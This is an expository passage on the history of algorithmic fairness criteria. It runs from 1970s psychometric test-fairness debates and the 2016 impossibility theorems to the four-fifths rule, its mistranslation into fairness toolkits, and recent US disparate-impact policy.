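Credit for each criterion is less certain than the dates suggest. Lewis (1979), in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, attributed equal true positive rates to Richard Darlington and predictive parity to Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass. The second attribution is doubtful because Einhorn and Bass wanted the applicants at each group's cut-off to have the same chance of success, while predictive parity concerns the average for everyone above it. The invented example cannot be used to test their rule because it records only who passed.

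### Darlington's proof

In 1971 Darlington restated the competing definitions in one notation and proved that they conflict. He used correlations between three things: a person's group A, test score R and outcome Y. His four criteria were

1. corr(A, R) = corr(A, Y) / corr(R, Y)
2. corr(A, R) = corr(A, Y)
3. corr(A, R) = corr(A, Y) × corr(R, Y)
4. corr(A, R) = 0

The first restates Cleary's criterion and the second Thorndike's. The third holds if group and score are uncorrelated after controlling for the outcome, and Cole noted that her own model satisfies it. The fourth is close to demographic parity.

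The proof takes one line of algebra. If the first two criteria both hold, then corr(A, Y) / corr(R, Y) = corr(A, Y), which rearranges to

corr(A, Y) × (1 − corr(R, Y)) = 0

The first two criteria conflict unless the groups do not differ in the outcome or the test predicts the outcome perfectly. Similar algebra shows that the third criterion conflicts with the first two except in the same circumstances.

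If the correlation between group and outcome is 0.2 and the test has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the four criteria require the correlation between group and score to be 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, respectively. With a less accurate test, the first figure rises and the third falls, so the test must separate the groups more to be fair by the first criterion and less to be fair by the third. If the test is inaccurate enough, no score can satisfy the first criterion, because it would require a correlation above 1.

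In the training course example, the correlation is 0.30 between group and outcome, 0.60 between test result and outcome, and 0.18 between group and test result. The third criterion holds because 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The first would require a correlation of 0.50 between group and test result, and the second would require 0.30.

Darlington described Thorndike's criterion as a compromise between the first and third, and warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the correlations in Darlington's proof match modern criteria such as equalized odds in general only when the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the multidimensional version of the bell curve. Yes-or-no outcomes such as re-arrest do not follow this distribution, so the match is not guaranteed for them.

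### COMPAS and the theorems of 2016

The argument over COMPAS, a risk score used in courts, repeated this conflict. ProPublica asked for equal false positive rates, and Northpointe defended calibration. Richard Sawyer, Nancy Cole and James Cole had described both positions in 1976. ProPublica's was "equal selection for equal success", which compares people with the same outcome, and Northpointe's was "equal treatment for equal prediction", which compares people with the same score. With COMPAS, however, being selected meant being rated high risk, which people wanted to avoid.

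Two theorems explained why Northpointe could not fix the tool to satisfy both sides. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published the first in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions on a risk score: it should be calibrated within groups, the average score among people who have the outcome should be the same in each group, and so should the average among people who do not.

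The proof is short. Call the average score of people with the outcome y and that of people without it x, and let p be a group's base rate. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

This rearranges to (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y). If two groups have different base rates but the same x and y, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1. The score must then be 1 for everyone who has the outcome and 0 for everyone else. So the three conditions can all hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

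Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) dealt with decisions instead of scores. Her result rests on the formula behind the invented bank's mixed record, rearranged to give the false positive rate. With PPV for the share of selected people who have the outcome, it reads

FPR = TPR × p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Predictive parity fixes the last fraction, so a difference in base rates has to show up in the error rates.

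The training course example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose "qualified" means "will be re-arrested" and "selected" means "labelled high risk". To give group b the same predictive value as group a (0.86) while identifying 24 of its 30 future arrestees, the tool can wrongly label only 4 of the other 70 people high risk, instead of 14. Group b's false positive rate falls to 6%, while group a's stays at 20%. The group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate, and in the Broward County data black defendants had the higher recorded rate of re-arrest.

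Darlington had shown much of this in 1971. He proved that plausible definitions of fairness conflict, and he found the same two exceptions, equal outcomes and perfect prediction.

The new theorems added to the earlier results because they do not assume normal distributions and they apply directly to yes-or-no outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so allowing a small tolerance does not remove the conflict. Chouldechova's identity lets a court or vendor calculate the size of the disparity from a tool's base rates and error rates, whereas Darlington's correlations do not show how many people a tool would wrongly label.

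Petersen and Novick came closer to Chouldechova, because they worked with selected and rejected people. But their 1976 paper contains a mistake that a computer scientist relying on it would have repeated. They dismissed equalized odds as impractical because they thought it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that it does not, and the training course is a counterexample, with equal error rates and base rates of 60% and 30%.

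### Why the research stalled

Hutchinson and Mitchell find that work on mathematical definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped soon after the 1976 journal issue. They base their explanation mostly on the writings of the participants, who had begun to think that the formulas concealed the real disagreement. Linn wrote in 1976 that "Values are implicit in the models" and that researchers needed to discuss those values openly. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt connected the definitions to ethical positions such as individualism and proportional representation. A correlation cannot settle whether a college owes more to its best-scoring applicants or to capable applicants from a disadvantaged group.

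Darlington had already suggested a way to make the values explicit. He rejected all four of his criteria and proposed that an institution choose a number, k, for how much predicted performance it would give up to select a member of a particular group. If k is 5 points, a minority applicant with a predicted score of 70 counts as equal to a majority applicant with 75. Petersen and Novick also moved towards weighing benefits and drawbacks, including the social benefit of reducing disadvantage. These proposals are more explicit than a formula that implies a value for k without stating it, but the institution still has to defend its number.

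Employers who wanted to comply with the law had little guidance. Lewis, a researcher at the Federal Aviation Administration, which trained air traffic controllers, compared Thorndike's ratio, equal true positive rates and predictive parity in a simulation. She generated 100 samples of 1,000 people, randomly assigned 100 people in each sample to a "minority", and found no compelling statistical reason to prefer one measure. But both groups came from the same population, so the three measures were bound to agree apart from chance. The simulation therefore did not show which measure to prefer when the groups differ, which was the case that mattered.

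Lewis concluded that the test user in that case was "in a dilemma". An employer might satisfy Thorndike's ratio by admitting more minority trainees, but then find that more of them failed the course. In the invented example, 14 of the 38 people selected from group b would fail, against 8 of the 56 from group a. Federal guidelines also treated dismissal from training as an employment decision, so the employer would have moved the problem from the entrance test to the final exam. Lewis expected the courts to decide which definition was acceptable.

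In a 2001 article with Michael Zieky, Nancy Cole called the research "ultimately disappointing" and wrote that there were "no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness". She added that measurement specialists and the public often viewed fairness differently. The public objected to the misuse of test results, which the specialists had done little to stop.

Hutchinson and Mitchell conclude that interest faded as researchers concentrated on identifying fairness unambiguously and lost touch with practical needs. Their explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the history. Lewis had a very practical need, and her problem was that the definitions led to conflicting recommendations.

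### Differential item functioning

While this debate was fading, other psychometricians were examining individual test questions, or items. A question shows differential item functioning if people of the same ability but different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Suppose that among students who scored 30 out of 40 on a vocabulary test, 70% of one group and 50% of another know the word "regatta". The testing company would flag the question and ask reviewers to explain the gap. If the reason is that one group has more experience of boats, the company can replace the question.

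Every criterion in the table depends on the later outcome, except the one close to demographic parity, which compares only group and score. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* points out that if the outcome is itself biased, a fair test may appear unfair. Item analysis avoids this problem because it needs only the answers to the test. It can also identify questions for the company to remove, whereas a finding that the test violates predictive parity cannot.

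But the company still has to decide which students have the same ability, usually by their total score. William Angoff of the Educational Testing Service called this "unsatisfactory" in 1987. FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of tests, quotes him in its *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT*. The total includes the questions under suspicion, so if every question disadvantages a group to the same degree, its members' totals fall too and no single question stands out. Camilli adds that statistical methods seldom detect questions that are merely offensive.

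Item analysis also conflicts with Cleary's older idea of an unbiased test. Item analysis is based on the idea that people of equal ability should have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. Cleary's definition requires that people with equal scores have the same predicted outcome. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) explain in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that psychologists long treated these two properties as nearly the same. If the groups differ in average ability, a test generally cannot have both. In some cases, a company could even remove bias in Cleary's sense by adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group, which would lower that group's scores until they no longer overpredicted the group's outcomes.

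Treating equally able people alike does not guarantee equal error rates either. In an example from Borsboom and colleagues, everyone is qualified, but some people are only just above the required level. The test wrongly rejects 16% of those people and 2% of the more able ones, whichever group they belong to. It therefore rejects 13% of a group in which 80% of people are just above the level, but 5% of a group in which 20% are. This violates equal opportunity, even though no individual would have fared differently in the other group. The training course is therefore a convenient but unusual example, because its error rates are equal.

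Test designers still use item analysis, though the group criteria did not last. The profession also came to treat fairness as more than a property of scores. Camilli notes that the 1999 edition of the profession's joint *Standards* was the first with a chapter on fairness, and *Educational Measurement* (2026) treats fairness as a concern at every stage, from test design to the use of results.

Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no equivalent in machine learning in 2019. They suggested comparing the input features of people from different groups who receive the same predicted score. A lender, for example, could check whether incomes differ by group among applicants with the same predicted chance of repaying. A difference would be a reason to examine the role of income more closely, but it would not prove unfairness.

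### What the rediscovery cost

Researchers probably spent less time deriving the criteria and proofs again than they would have spent finding them in journals of educational measurement, since most of the criteria are one line long and the proofs take only a few more.

It is harder to say whether the COMPAS dispute would have gone differently. Someone who knew the 1976 literature could have pointed out immediately that ProPublica and Northpointe were using incompatible definitions. But the two sides were journalists and a software company, and they might still have had the same dispute even if computer scientists had read that literature. It also would not have told a judge which definition to prefer.

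The loss of the psychometricians' later conclusions was more serious. By 1976 they had learned that choosing a criterion means choosing between people's interests. They also distinguished a test from its use. Flaugher (1973), in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, pointed out that an institution can use a biased test fairly and an unbiased one unfairly. Hutchinson and Mitchell found that this discussion was largely implicit or missing in machine learning, where researchers sometimes trained a model to be "fair" at one threshold although users could choose another. If machine learning researchers had started from these conclusions, they might have spent less effort proposing more definitions. Nobody can show this, and the psychometricians themselves had to produce many definitions before they lost faith in them.

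Defenders can reply that independent rediscovery is common in science and need not imply carelessness. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that it was the normal pattern. Psychometricians also overlooked earlier work. More than thirty years after Darlington's proof, Borsboom and his coauthors asked several colleagues whether a test that treats equally able people alike would also be equally accurate in each group, and they thought it would. Hutchinson and Mitchell establish that the older formulas came first, but they did not examine which modern authors knew of them. They presented their history at the field's own conference less than three years after the COMPAS story appeared, so the neglect did not last long after the subject became prominent.

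The defenders' better argument is that new methods came with the old definitions. Cole found each group's cut-off by trial and error, using printed tables, and had to assume that scores and performance were normally distributed. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro published a method that takes the scores of an existing model, whatever their distribution, and adjusts the decisions to satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds with the least loss of accuracy. The method doesn't require retraining, so a company can use it on a model it has bought. Other researchers trained models to make predictions from which a second model could not infer a person's group, and psychometricians in 1976 had no comparable method.

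Hardt and colleagues' method nevertheless applies different cut-offs to different groups, as Thorndike and Cole had already done. Borsboom and colleagues write that many people consider this unfair, "if not simply illegal".

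## Disparate impact in law and in software

The psychometricians of the 1970s wrote their formulas because Congress had made discrimination in hiring illegal. US judges facing the same disputes over tests developed a legal doctrine, disparate impact, instead of a formula. It imposes liability for a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without adequate justification. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute.

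In 2015 a group of computer scientists gave the name "disparate impact" to a ratio of two selection rates, and the usage spread to research papers and software. This is the clearest case of mistranslation in fair machine learning, because anyone can compare the published legal and technical definitions.

### From Griggs to the 1991 statute

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This sounds like a rule about employers' reasons, but the Supreme Court read it more broadly in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded black applicants. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court held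 that, even when an employer has good intentions, Title VII prohibits requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" against a group, unless the employer can show that they relate to the job.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion critical of the doctrine, notes that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect.

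In 1989 the Court made disparate impact claims harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other employees were white. The Court held that this contrast was not enough to support a claim, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. It also held that claimants had to prove that a practice lacked a business justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute and overrode the ruling on justification, but it kept the requirement to identify a practice.

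Suppose a fire department makes applicants carry a 40-kilogram load up ten flights of stairs, and far more women than men fail. Under the 1991 statute, a woman who sues has to show that this particular test causes a disparity. Showing that the department employs few women is not enough, since few may have applied. If she succeeds, the department must demonstrate that the test is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", for instance with evidence that firefighters carry such loads.

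Even then the claimant can win if she identifies an alternative that would meet the department's needs with less disparity, and the department refuses to adopt it. A test with a lighter load might predict performance equally well. Very few claimants succeed by this route, according to Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. (Pauline Kim is a law professor, and Manish Raghavan helped prove the 2016 theorem on calibrated risk scores.)

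Statistics matter mostly at the start of a disparate impact lawsuit, when they help establish a prima facie case, which is enough evidence to require an answer from the employer. The employer can then try to justify the disparity, so its size alone does not determine whether it is lawful.

### Whom to compare, and with what test

To show a disparity, the claimant has to choose a population for comparison, and the choice can decide the case. Suppose 100 women and 900 men apply to a city's fire department, which hires 10 of the women and 90 of the men. Both groups are hired at a rate of 10%, so there is no disparity among applicants. But women are about half of the city's residents and only a tenth of the recruits, so a comparison with residents shows a large disparity.

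Figures for applicants leave out part of the test's effect if some women did not apply because they had heard about the stairs. Watkins and Chen, who also use firefighters as an example, point out that a comparison with residents requires a decision about which residents to count. For a fire service in Brooklyn, they could be the residents of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Courts have rejected some claims because the comparison population was too broad and accepted general population figures in others, depending on the facts and on what Congress intended in the statute.

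The court also needs to know whether chance could explain the gap. The usual tools are the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test. Both give the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two groups had the same chance of selection. Courts conventionally treat a gap as statistically significant if this probability, called the p-value, is below a cut-off such as 5%.

Fisher's test and the chi-squared test can disagree about whether a disparity is statistically significant. In a 2016 federal court decision in a case against San Francisco, one expert used Fisher's test and found no significant disparity, while another used the chi-squared test and found one. Some courts also ask whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice, even if it is statistically significant.

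Hiring software makes the choice of comparison population even harder. Raghavan and Kim describe a tool that searches a recruitment platform and recommends the ten best profiles for a job. Nobody has applied for the job, so the comparison population could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone with suitable qualifications. The tool's seller has an interest in choosing whichever population makes the tool look best.

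### A compromise between 70% and 90%

The four-fifths rule flags any group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Watkins and Chen trace it to guidelines that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. They found no official explanation of the figure, but they quote an account of a meeting where the guidelines were drafted. According to that account, the drafters wanted a statistical test but knew the commission's consultants would be unable to run one, so they used a fixed threshold instead. One camp favored 70% and another favored 90%, and they settled on 80%.

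By 1974 the federal office that supervised government contractors was using the rule to decide which employers to examine more closely. Four federal agencies then included it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces Title VII. It had as many as 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to find the serious cases.

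Under the Guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of "adverse impact". An employer has to validate its test only if the test has an adverse impact. Validation means showing, by professional standards, that the test measures or predicts job performance.

Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small or if a recruitment drive has changed who applied. In official questions and answers, the agencies explained that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition".

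Courts have mostly treated the four-fifths rule as only a rule of thumb, as the Supreme Court described it in 1988, and judges now put more weight on significance tests. In *EEOC v. Schuster Co.* (2021), a federal court decided that an employer could not defeat a claim merely by satisfying the rule. A ratio below 80% is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. The rule also does not extend to all areas of discrimination law. The federal regulations on fair lending, for example, do not mention it.

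### From the rule to the formula

Michael Feldman and colleagues proposed the disparate impact metric in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015). Let C be the decision and X the protected attribute, with 1 for the majority group and 0 for the minority. By their definition, a dataset has disparate impact if

P(C = yes | X = 0) / P(C = yes | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

Watkins and Chen list the changes that turn the wording of the Guidelines into this formula. The most serious is that the formula defines disparate impact as a low ratio, whereas under the Guidelines certain agencies will generally regard a low ratio as evidence. Even if the fire department proved that its test was essential and that no alternative existed, its data would still have "disparate impact" under the formula.

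The formula also extends the rule from hiring to any decision with a good and a bad result. Watkins and Chen do not count this extension as a logical error, but it works only if everyone knows which result is good. A job offer is usually good, though not if the work is exploitative. Bail is less clearly good for a defendant who cannot afford it. Feldman and colleagues themselves called the language of positive and negative outcomes "an awkward fit" for selection decisions.

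The formula also changes which groups are compared. The Guidelines compare every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, whereas the formula allows only two groups and compares the minority with the majority, even if the majority's rate is not the highest. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 applicants from the majority, 60 of 100 from group b and 42 of 100 from group c. Under the Guidelines, the ratio for group c is 42/60 = 0.70, which is below the four-fifths threshold. To use the formula, an analyst might merge groups b and c into one minority with a selection rate of 51%, which gives a ratio of 51/50 = 1.02. If the analyst instead compares group c alone with the majority, the ratio is 42/50 = 0.84. Both ratios are above four-fifths, so neither comparison flags group c's disadvantage.

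Finally, the formula uses the people in the dataset as the comparison population. A programmer therefore chooses that population by loading a file, perhaps without noticing, while lawyers may spend months arguing about whether to count applicants, residents of Brooklyn or residents of New York City.

Watkins and Chen show that an analyst can correct the ratio's treatment of groups by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group and reporting the lowest result. For the employer above, this gives 0.70, the same result as under the Guidelines. But the corrected ratio still leaves out the employer's justification and the search for an alternative, so Watkins and Chen ask researchers to stop calling any such ratio "disparate impact".

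Watkins and Chen acknowledge that the 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues adopted the 80% figure for "notational convenience only", and that its influence on later software is hard to establish. But the paper also offered the disparate impact remover, which alters a dataset until it passes. In law, the remedy depends on what caused the disparity and on which statute applies. For instance, a court might order an employer to replace its test, which altering a record of past results would not achieve.

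### Where the ratio misleads

Whatever its legal status, the ratio is not a very reliable warning sign, as three invented cases show.

| Selected or passed | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 against 6 of 10 | 0.67 | Fails | Easily (p = 0.66) |
| 8,000 of 10,000 against 8,500 of 10,000 | 0.94 | Passes | Almost certainly not (p ≈ 10⁻²⁰) |
| 95% against 98% | 0.97 | Passes | Depends on the numbers |

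In the small company, luck would produce a gap at least this large about two times in three even if both groups had the same chance of selection. If one place had gone to the other group, the selection rates would have been equal. Even a much larger sample may be too small to rule out luck. Raghavan and Kim contrast a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women with one that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and call the second disparity "clearly more meaningful". They are right, but its p-value on a chi-squared test is about 0.10, so it would not be significant at the 5% level either.

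The ratio measures only the size of a gap, so the large company passes comfortably even though chance is not a credible explanation of its gap. If the company had selected both groups at the higher rate, 500 more people from the disadvantaged group would have got through. With enough data, however, a significance test will detect gaps too small to matter. Courts therefore consider both the size of a gap and its statistical significance.

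In the third case, even the size of the disparity depends on whether one compares pass rates or failure rates. The pass rates of 95% and 98% are nearly the same, but the failure rates are 5% and 2%, so members of one group are 2.5 times as likely to fail. This gap would be statistically significant with 1,000 people in each group but not with 100. The legal scholar Elaine Shoben wrote about such conflicts between pass rates and failure rates in the 1970s. Watkins and Chen cite her work but wrongly state that switching from selection to rejection turns the ratio into its reciprocal. Here the ratio of pass rates is 0.97, which has a reciprocal of 1.03, while the ratio of failure rates is 2.5.

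The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, one employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. Another hires 90% and 73%, a ratio of 0.81. Only the first fails the rule, though the second employer's practice affects a far larger share of black applicants.

### The threshold in fairness toolkits

Programmers often meet these ideas through fairness toolkits. Watkins and Chen surveyed seven toolkits on 16 February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. The toolkits' recommendations may have changed since then.

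Some of the documentation was wrong about the law. Audit-AI, a toolkit from the hiring company pymetrics, called the four-fifths ratio "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas used a range from 0.8 to 1.25 (1.25 is the reciprocal of 0.8) and applied it to other measures, including false positive rates, which are unrelated to the rule. Fairplay's product for mortgage lenders highlighted ratios below 80%, although fair lending regulations contain no such threshold.

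Other developers were more cautious. H2O.ai acknowledged in its published workflow that the threshold might not be relevant to other measures, though a company blog post seemed to extend the rule to all public policy decisions. Microsoft suggested no threshold in Fairlearn, avoided the name "disparate impact" and warned users about using a method from one setting in another.

Fairlearn matters for judging the scale of the problem because it accounted for about 392,000 of the downloads that Watkins and Chen cite as a reason for concern. The three other packages with download counts had about 284,000 between them. Downloads are also a poor measure of users, since one person may download a package many times. However, a cautious toolkit does not ensure that people will use it cautiously. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, did not find one, and borrowed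 the 80% figure from IBM's AI Fairness 360.

### The ratio as a training target

Courts use statistics to examine decisions that an employer has already made. Developers can use the ratio much earlier, as a condition that a model must meet. Raghavan and Kim explain that a learning algorithm ordinarily has to find the most accurate model, but with this constraint it has to find the most accurate model among those with a ratio of at least four-fifths. Vendors of hiring software tend to use a less automatic method. They build a model, compare selection rates, remove the features that contribute to any large gap, and repeat until the model passes.

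The ratio, like demographic parity, does not measure whether the model picks the right people. In a lawsuit there may be no better measure, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. A developer usually has more information, such as how long past employees stayed or how much they sold. The developer can use these records to check calibration within groups and whether the model predicts equally well for each group, neither of which the ratio shows.

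The result also depends on the test data. Suppose a model selects 50 of 100 people from one group and 30 of 100 from another, a ratio of 0.60. The company then adds 20 excellent candidates from the second group to its test data, and the model selects all of them. The second group's rate rises to 50 of 120, or 42%, and the ratio to 0.83, although the model will treat real applicants exactly as before. Even if a company chooses its test data honestly, a model that passes with applicants in New York may fail with those in Atlanta.

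Developers can also choose a cut-off at which the groups' selection rates happen to match, even though the scores favor one group overall. If a recruiter then interviews people in order of their scores, the lower-scoring group is disadvantaged at that stage, after the software has passed the test.

Industrial psychologists have long calculated selection ratios before introducing a test, so calculating them early is not itself the problem. But psychologists consider the ratios alongside other evidence, and a person with relevant expertise decides whether to revise the test. An automatic method makes the trade-off that the developer specified in advance. If the developer would also object to a model that relies heavily on where applicants went to college, but did not think to specify this, that objection will not affect the model.

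Raghavan and Kim recommend keeping comparisons of selection rates and combining them with tests that use outcomes. Because these comparisons do not use recorded outcomes, they can reveal a gap that biased performance reviews would hide. They can also encourage firms to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity.

### The Guidelines and the statute in 2025 and 2026

The US government turned against the Guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule while researchers were explaining what the rule meant. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which opposed disparate-impact doctrine to the extent that it sets up "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional.

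The EEOC, whose chair had requested the opinion, then planned to withdraw the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the commission expected to finish withdrawing the main guidelines in November, with effect from January 2027. A separate proposal would remove the duty to keep records of selection by race and sex. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House, where it was under review in October 2026. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reported that the commission also voted in October to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories.

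The commission can withdraw its own guidance, but only Congress can amend Title VII, and an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel does not bind the courts. According to National Law Review, private claimants and state agencies can still bring disparate impact cases. Some states and cities are adding requirements, including bias audits of automated hiring tools. The EEOC has said its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines.

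Employers could even be worse off without the Guidelines, which gave them a recognized method for proving that a test was necessary. They would still need to prove it, but would be less certain what evidence a court would accept.

The Office of Legal Counsel bases its argument on the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. Almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its requirements until they produce acceptable racial figures. The office argues that the government may not push employers into discrimination that it could not lawfully commit itself. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this violated Title VII.

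The office would keep disparate impact only to detect practices that are probably intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that a practice was a rational or helpful way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks would count as job-related unless the claimant showed otherwise. Every claimant would also have to identify an equally effective alternative.

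Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the existing doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows says that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. That test suits AI because AI systems may reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. This is a good argument against making intent the test, because a model can exclude a group without anyone having wanted it to.

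Parts of the office's opinion also fit the statute poorly. As the office itself describes it, the 1991 Act requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job-related, and the alternative becomes an issue only if the employer succeeds. In its conclusions, however, the office presumes that many practices are job-related and requires an alternative in every case. Its list of presumptively acceptable requirements includes high school graduation and aptitude tests, which closely resemble the requirements that the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. The office replies that Duke Power's history suggested intentional discrimination, and that statutes should be read to avoid conflict with the Constitution.

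Its constitutional concern has better support. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact liability but warned of "serious constitutional questions" if courts imposed it solely because of a statistical disparity. The Court has not decided whether Title VII's own provisions are constitutional. Under the Guidelines, a disparity alone is not enough for liability, since an employer can validate its test. But validation is expensive, and the office counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation depending on the method. The more it costs to justify a test, the more tempting it is to adjust the numbers instead. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how hard it should be for an employer with a good test to prove it.

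The office's objection applies more strongly to the disparate impact metric than to the legal doctrine. An employer with unequal selection rates can win in court by justifying its test. A developer whose model must satisfy the 80% ratio has no such defense and must change the selection rates even if the original ones were justified. The office says the law pressures employers to do nearly the same thing.

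### Documented and predicted harm

The mistranslation is well documented. Several toolkits gave users a false or misleading account of the law, and vendors of hiring software adjust models until they pass statistical tests. *Schuster* also shows that a court will reject the four-fifths rule as a complete defense.

The consequences of the mistake are much less clear. Watkins and Chen say they do not yet have data on how the toolkits affect communities, and they name no company that lost a case because it relied on one. They predict that companies will treat a passing ratio as a certificate of compliance and skip the more expensive work of finding and reducing discrimination. This prediction is plausible because calculating a ratio costs almost nothing.

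Critics also predict two kinds of legal harm, one to companies and one to rejected applicants. A company may trust the metric and lose in court. Or, as Raghavan and Kim worry, a company may design its model to pass the tests that courts use, so that rejected applicants cannot assemble a prima facie case even if the model is unfair. The outcome depends partly on which tests the company chose. A company that satisfies only the ratio can still be sued, as the one that selected 8,000 and 8,500 people could be, but a company that also satisfies the significance tests may be very hard to sue.

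Changes in federal policy reduce the risk that the EEOC will bring such a case, but not the risk of a private lawsuit. They may also make harm to applicants harder to detect. The EEOC plans to end the annual reports in which larger employers state the race and sex of their employees by type of job. According to the law firm Seyfarth, this would eliminate the federal government's most comprehensive source of demographic information about US workforces.

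## Intent, group-conscious decisions and justification in discrimination law

An employer that finds a racial gap in its hiring scores may want to correct the model before anyone brings a disparate impact claim. The correction usually requires knowing applicants' race and acting on it, and the people who lose out may then sue for disparate treatment. Most fair machine learning methods use protected attributes in some way. Whether an organisation may lawfully adopt these methods depends on parts of discrimination law that computer scientists have often described inaccurately.

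### Five borrowed terms

Xiang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji compared how computer science papers use legal terms with what those terms mean in US law. In the papers, "discrimination" tends to mean an unjust correlation between a protected attribute and some result, such as an error rate. US statutes define it mainly by motive and causation, so a correlation is at most evidence of discrimination. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) cites *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), where the Supreme Court treated a prosecutor's reason for removing jurors as race-neutral even though applying it might remove a disproportionate number of Latino people.

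The statutes also apply only to certain areas of life. ProPublica reported that advertisers could exclude Facebook users by ethnicity. The private lawsuits and federal charges that followed covered only advertisements for housing, jobs and credit, and Facebook restricted targeting only for those advertisements.

US discrimination law protects people of every race and sex, though researchers often use "protected class" as if it meant minorities. Many landmark cases had white plaintiffs. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), a white applicant challenged a medical school that reserved 16 of its 100 places for disadvantaged minorities, and the Supreme Court struck the reservation down. Xiang and Raji ask researchers to consider whether they would want the majority to use their fairness definitions against a minority. Demographic parity and equalized odds allow this because,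 like the law, they are symmetrical between groups.

Papers commonly define "disparate treatment" as using the protected attribute in a decision. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), by the law professor Pauline Kim, gives examples that show this definition is both too narrow and too broad. Kim imagines a designer who uses data on race to find close substitutes for it, then trains a model on those substitutes to exclude a group. The designer has plainly discriminated, even though the finished model never receives anyone's race. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), another of her examples, an employer advertised a post nationally to attract a more diverse field. A federal appeals court found no discrimination against a man who lost out to a woman, because he only had to compete with more people.

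Xiang and Raji stress that disparate treatment depends on intent, which an algorithm cannot have. The relevant intent belongs to the people who build and use the algorithm, and it need not be hostile. The Supreme Court has ruled that a pension plan may not charge women more than men, even though women in the relevant population lived about five years longer on average. A developer therefore cannot defend using sex in a model just by showing that it makes predictions more accurate.

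"Affirmative action" has changed its meaning too. Dwork and colleagues used "fair affirmative action" for a proposal that guaranteed equal selection rates while treating similar people as similarly as possible. In US law, a numerical guarantee is the hardest kind of affirmative action to defend. The University of Michigan lost *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003) because it gave minority applicants 20 points in a 150-point admissions system. Its law school won *Grutter v. Bollinger* the same year because it considered race in individual assessments, without fixed points. Xiang and Raji conclude that universities protected themselves by leaving unclear how much race counted, and that a developer who copied them would make the model more opaque.

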